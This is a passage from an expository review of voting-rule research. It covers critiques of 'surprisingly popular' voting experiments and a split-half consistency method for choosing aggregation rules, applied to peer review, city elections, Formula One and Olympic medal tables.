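Within a single question, the choice among the three rules makes little difference, but adding predictions helps a great deal. For four items, Borda's correlation of 0.14 means that 57% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.65 means that about 83% are. Votes were least accurate for paintings, with an average correlation of −0.10 for four items, but predictions raised it to 0.56. For countries, where workers knew more, predictions raised it from 0.35 to 0.72.

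### Doubts about the size of the gain

These gains are surprisingly large for votes that are close to random, and there are reasons for caution. Workers predicted only which order would be most common, so the researchers had to convert each prediction into a percentage. In the 2021 study, they chose the conversion using 15 of the 60 questions, but the published averages cover all 60, including those 15.

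The formula printed in the 2024 paper treats the two items in a pair, x and y, differently. If every voter expects to be in the majority, it uses 55% as the agreement expected by voters who put x above y, but 90% for voters who put y above x. Item x then wins with any share of the votes above 18%. If the program always took the truly higher item as x, the formula would favour the right answer even when the votes held no information, whereas if it chose x at random, the asymmetry would only add noise.

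The printed steps don't specify how the program chooses x. Hosseini and colleagues found that other values worked too, as long as one was above one half and the other below. Some of these values treat both items equally, so the asymmetry may not explain much of the gain. Anyone can check this because the dataset and its code are public.

The results for whole lists have a separate problem, because the researchers chose the items in each question to be exactly six places apart in the true order, which an organiser who didn't know that order could not do. In the lists of 36, two items share a question only if their true ranks differ by 6, 12, 18 or 24, so no chain of comparisons connects the top-ranked item to the second-ranked one. Even with every answer correct, a rule that treats all items alike could at best sort the list into six groups, with ranks 1 to 6 in the first, 7 to 12 in the second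 and so on, and would have to order the items within each group at random. That leaves 90 of the 630 pairs to chance and gives an average correlation of about 0.86.

Hosseini and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 for maximin with predictions when workers named an unordered top three and predicted a ranking. Maximin with votes alone also scored about 0.40 on the whole list in nearly every format, although it did little better than chance within questions. Something other than the workers' answers probably helped to order the items. The program may have broken ties using the order in which the items were stored. The results within questions avoid this problem, so they are better evidence for the method.

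The evidence that hidden experts explain the gain is also weak. The 2024 study fitted a model with two groups of voters and estimated that fewer than 20% were experts. In the fitted model, the experts' own rankings were close to the truth and their predictions of others' rankings were further from it, as the method requires. But the researchers assumed that there were two groups, and their starting assumptions already placed the experts' votes near the truth and their predictions far from it.

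According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024), researchers do not yet fully understand when surprisingly popular voting recovers the true ranking or how many votes and predictions it needs. Predictions can clearly contain information that votes lack, but it is too early to expect gains of this size elsewhere.

### Short questions and paid workers

All these workers ranked between two and six items at a time, too few to test what the theory predicts for long ballots. At φ = 0.5, the truly last of four items comes first on one ballot in 15, compared with about one in a million for the truly last of 20. Plurality's errors in Mao and colleagues' experiment are therefore little guide to how much worse it would do with 20 items.

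The researchers also controlled how far apart the items were. Mao and colleagues spaced their dots and puzzles evenly, as in their Thurstone simulations, so neither the experiment nor the simulations show how the rules compare when the gaps are uneven. None of the experiments tested veto, and Mao and colleagues did not test Copeland.

All the voters were paid online workers, and their pay did not depend on accuracy. In the "surprisingly popular" studies, they earned 50 cents for completing the survey and another 50 cents for remembering one of their answers. In the dot studies that also asked for guesses, they earned about a dollar for five minutes' work. Such voters may be careless more often than committee members, and a few wild ballots affect Borda more than plurality. The workers also voted alone, so the experiments can't show what happens when voters discuss the items first and persuade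 one another.

Researchers can look up the correct answers for dots, puzzle moves, populations and sale prices, but most groups that need to combine rankings have no correct answer to check against.

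## Choosing a rule when the true order is unknown

When a committee ranks research proposals or a city ranks candidates, nobody can look up the correct order afterwards to see which voting rule came closest. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes a method called Aggregation by Consistency, which needs only the votes. It splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each rule being compared to both groups separately, and picks the rule whose two rankings disagree least. It then applies that rule to all the votes.

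### Splitting the votes

A coin toss puts each voter in one group or the other, so the groups can differ in size. The method picks the rule f with the smallest value of

E[ KT( f(group 1), f(group 2) ) ],

where E is the average over all possible splits. KT is the Kendall tau distance with a charge for ties:

KT = pairs in opposite order + ½ × pairs tied in at least one of the two rankings.

The penalty for ties prevents a rule that always ties every item from looking perfectly consistent just because it never puts a pair in opposite orders. Such a rule receives a penalty equal to half the number of pairs, which is also the average number of pairs that two random rankings order differently.

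Suppose six voters rank three items. Two submit abc, two submit acb and two submit bca. One split puts both abc voters and one bca voter in group 1, and both acb voters and the other bca voter in group 2. The table gives the results for this split and the average over all 64 splits.

| Rule | Group 1 | Group 2 | Disagreement | Average over all splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | abc | abc | 0 | 0.77 |
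| Copeland | abc | acb | 1 | 1.36 |
| Borda | a and b tied, then c | acb | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| Veto | bac | cab | 3 | 2.44 |

The method picks plurality. Item c has no first places, so plurality can't rank it above a or b in either group. Only a and b can be ranked in opposite orders in the two groups, and this happens in 14 of the 64 splits. Veto does badly because each item has two last places, so if one item has fewer last places than another in group 1, it must have more in group 2. Even the rule that ties everything, with a disagreement of 1.5, does better than veto. Plurality, Copeland and Borda all return abc on the full set of six votes, so the choice among those three doesn't affect the result.

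With more voters, the researchers usually average over ten random splits instead of all of them. The rules compared can also include every possible scoring rule. *Optimizing Voting Rules for Social Welfare and Beyond* (Armstrong, Kabra and Mattei, 2026) describes the software that searches for the best points. It repeatedly changes the points for one position at random and keeps any change that reduces disagreement. It also keeps a few changes that don't, to avoid getting stuck. This search may miss the best rule. Even deciding whether any scoring rule gives perfect agreement on a single split is NP-complete.

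### Why consistency might indicate accuracy

Part of the argument comes from existing practice. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two panels review the same papers. The panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers, and many people took this as a sign that the decisions were arbitrary. Similarly, when statisticians sort data into clusters, they often choose the number of clusters that gives the most stable results on repeated samples, which tends to improve accuracy.

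There is also an argument from statistics. If X and Y are independent estimates of the same number, made by the same method from separate samples, then

E[(X − Y)²] = 2 × variance of X.

The average squared error of an estimate equals its variance plus the square of its bias. If every available method is unbiased, meaning right on average, the one whose estimates vary least is the most accurate.

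Voting rules have no exact equivalent of being unbiased, so the researchers require every rule they consider to treat all voters alike and all items alike. This excludes the rule that always returns the ranking abc, which is perfectly consistent because it ignores the votes. It also excludes the dictator rule, whose chosen voter can be in only one of the two groups.

But reversed Borda meets both requirements too. It is exactly as consistent as Borda on every set of votes, because reversing two rankings doesn't change the distance between them. The organiser has to exclude it with another requirement, such as that a rule must follow the voters when they all agree.

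When the method was tested on Mallows and Plackett–Luce simulations, where the true order was known, rules with less disagreement between groups also tended to come closer to the truth. Kemeny was the most consistent rule under Mallows noise, and the maximum likelihood rule for Plackett–Luce was the most consistent under Plackett–Luce noise, so the method would pick the right estimator in both cases even if the noise model were unknown. These results are encouraging, but both models assume independent voters whose errors centre on the true order. Copeland was not among the rules tested.

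### Consistent but wrong

The eleven-vote profile from earlier shows what can go wrong under other kinds of noise. Suppose 220 voters submit rankings in the same proportions, with 80 for abc, 40 for bac, 60 for bca and 40 for cab. A majority of 120 to 100 prefers a to b, but b has 40 more Borda points than a. If we split these voters randomly into two groups, the groups' majorities disagree on a and b about 18% of the time, while their Borda rankings disagree on that pair only about 5% of the time. Borda is also more consistent on a and c. Between Borda and Copeland, the method therefore picks Borda and returns bac.

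If the true order is abc, the method has picked the wrong rule. More votes don't help. With 2,200 votes in the same proportions, each rule almost always reproduces its own order, but the two orders still differ.

A mistake that most voters share, like the one about the capital of Pennsylvania, is just as hard to detect, because it appears in both groups.

Splitting also tests each rule on about half as many votes as it will combine in use, and the best rule can depend on the number of votes. In one of Truchon and Gordon's simulations with five skaters, Borda was the worst of four rules when there were three judges and the best when there were nine. Splitting could therefore reject a rule that works poorly on the smaller groups but would work well on the full panel.

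An organiser who knows part of the true order has a better test. *Optimizing Positional Scoring Rules for Rank Aggregation* studies this case for workers who each rank a few items, and looks for the scoring rule whose output comes closest to the known part of the order. Comparing outputs with the known part can reveal a shared bias, provided that voters make similar mistakes on the known and unknown items.

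### How the choice responds to changes in the votes

The researchers also judge the method by axioms for choosing rules. One of them, reversal symmetry, requires that if every voter's ranking is reversed, the chosen scoring rule is reversed as well. Plurality becomes veto, while Borda stays the same. The method satisfies this axiom because the reversed rule returns the reversed ranking for each group, and reversing both groups' rankings doesn't change the distance between them.

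Another axiom covers votes in which only the first place carries information. Suppose we copy each ballot many times, keeping its first place fixed and putting the other items in every possible order equally often. If there are enough copies and plurality has no ties, the method should pick only plurality. It does, because points for lower places add random differences between the two groups.

Choosing the rule whose output gives voters the most satisfaction fails this test, however one measures satisfaction. On these shuffled ballots, every scoring rule returns the same ranking as plurality, so a measure based only on the final ranking can't distinguish between them. Splitting the voters can distinguish between them, which is useful if the organiser plans to use the chosen rule again on similar votes.

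The method fails union consistency, an axiom requiring that if a method picks the same rule for two separate electorates, it also picks that rule when they merge. The researchers prove that no method that treats voters alike can satisfy this axiom together with the other two. They consider the failure minor because a rule that suits two groups separately need not suit a mixture of them. For instance, with a single voter, every sensible rule returns that voter's ranking.

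Moving an item up on some ballots can also make it fall in the result, even if this never happens under any of the candidate rules. In one example with a large electorate, the candidate rules are plurality and veto. The method first picks veto, which returns abcd. A fifth of the voters then move b up one place and change nothing else. Plurality becomes the more consistent rule, and it returns dcba. Item b falls from second to third because voters raised it.

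Any method that treats voters alike and satisfies reversal symmetry can produce a result like this. In tests on simulated and real votes with ten or more items, such failures and violations of union consistency each occurred less than 5% of the time, except when the votes were purely random.

Organisers can still guarantee some properties by restricting which rules the method can choose from. If every one of those rules puts first any item that beats all others head to head, the final result will too.

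### Peer review

The clearest figures come from reviews of proposals for telescope time. Reviewers had scored the proposals rather than ranking them, so the researchers split each proposal's scores into two halves, combined each half into a single score, and ranked the proposals once for each half. They used 119 proposals with six to eight scores each and averaged the disagreement between the two rankings over 1,000 splits. Disagreement is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when they are opposite.

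| Way of combining scores | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest scores | 0.371 |
| Highest score | 0.409 |
| Lowest score | 0.444 |

Using the mean instead of the highest score reduces disagreement by 11%. This is a reason not to rank proposals by their highest score, unless the committee wants to fund proposals that divide opinion. Even with the mean, the two halves disagree on more than a third of the pairs, counting each tie as half a disagreement.

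The researchers also studied two rounds of 1,635 and 1,729 proposals for ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile. Each reviewer ranked ten proposals, and each proposal had ten reviewers. A random split may put most of a proposal's reviews in one group, so the researchers gave such proposals less weight. A proposal with five reviews in each group had a weight of 1, one with three reviews in one group and seven in the other had a weight of 0.23, and one with all ten in the same group had a weight of 0. The weight of each pair of proposals was the product of their individual weights.

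Borda, the Plackett–Luce rule and the optimised scoring rule had similarly low disagreement. Plurality and veto did worse, partly because they use only one position on each ballot. Dropping each proposal's best and worst ranks before calculating Borda scores, a change that ALMA's analysts had considered, made the results less consistent. Kemeny also did clearly worse than Borda, but the program had only 15 minutes per split to search for the Kemeny ranking, so this is weak evidence against the rule itself.

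ALMA needs to decide which proposals to accept, not to rank all of them. When the researchers compared only the top 240 proposals from each group, the order of the rules was similar.

### Elections and contests

Random splits reveal less about large elections. The researchers report results for 25 city elections in the United States from 2008 to 2012, with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both groups in every split, but which rule did so varied between elections. The cities had used instant-runoff voting, which eliminates candidates in rounds, and in some elections this was the least consistent rule. The researchers had already excluded ten elections where the test could not help choose a rule because every rule was perfectly consistent.

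In the Formula One data, each race counts as a voter that ranks the drivers. The data covers 27 seasons between 1991 and 2018, with about 14 races and 21 drivers per season. The sport changed its points system twice in this period. The next table gives the points for some finishing places as a share of the winner's points, assuming 20 drivers.

| Rule | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
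| Plurality | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Formula One, 1991–2002 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Formula One, 2003–2009 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Formula One, 2010–2018 | 72% | 60% | 40% | 4% |
| Borda | 95% | 89% | 79% | 53% |
| Veto | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each change made the results more consistent. The newer points also did better on races from the other periods, so the improvement doesn't just come from more predictable racing. The recent points were considerably more consistent than Borda, plurality or veto. One likely reason they beat Borda is that a breakdown can drop a leading driver to the back. Under Borda, a driver who drops from first to last loses 19 times as many points as one who drops from first to second, while under the 2010 points the driver loses less than four times as many.

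The optimised scoring rule gave some further improvement. The paper reports its consistency but not the points it gave, so readers can't tell how close it was to Borda or the official points. Armstrong and colleagues describe the optimised rules as "significantly outperforming others". That is too strong for the ALMA data, where the optimised rule was about as consistent as Borda. They also used the same random splits to find the points and measure the improvement, which favours the optimised rule. Testing it on new splits, or preferably on later seasons, would give a fairer estimate.

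For the Olympics, the researchers treated each event as a voter that ranks the countries that won medals. Counting all medals equally was much more consistent than the standard voting rules, and the optimised points rarely improved on it. Splitting the events can't settle how much more a gold should count than a bronze, because that depends on what the medal table is supposed to reward.

### When people legitimately disagree

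The researchers object to assuming that a true order exists when people have legitimate differences of opinion, as they do about politics or how an AI system should behave. Trying several noise models and keeping the best fit doesn't answer this objection, because they all assume a true order. Insisting on a maximum likelihood estimator would also exclude many rules with attractive properties.

Consistency can still matter in these cases if a small group of evaluators represents a larger public, because a consistent rule makes the result depend less on who happened to be chosen. That doesn't show that the result is a fair compromise. If everyone affected has already voted, there is no larger public to represent, and the argument for consistency is weaker.

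The researchers suggest choosing a rule once and keeping it for later votes, so that an incumbent can't switch to a more favourable one. But the method treats the votes as fixed, and people may vote differently once they know how the organiser will choose or apply the rule. Testing new rules on old results has the same problem. Formula One gave no points for seventh place in the 1990s, and drivers might have raced differently if it had.
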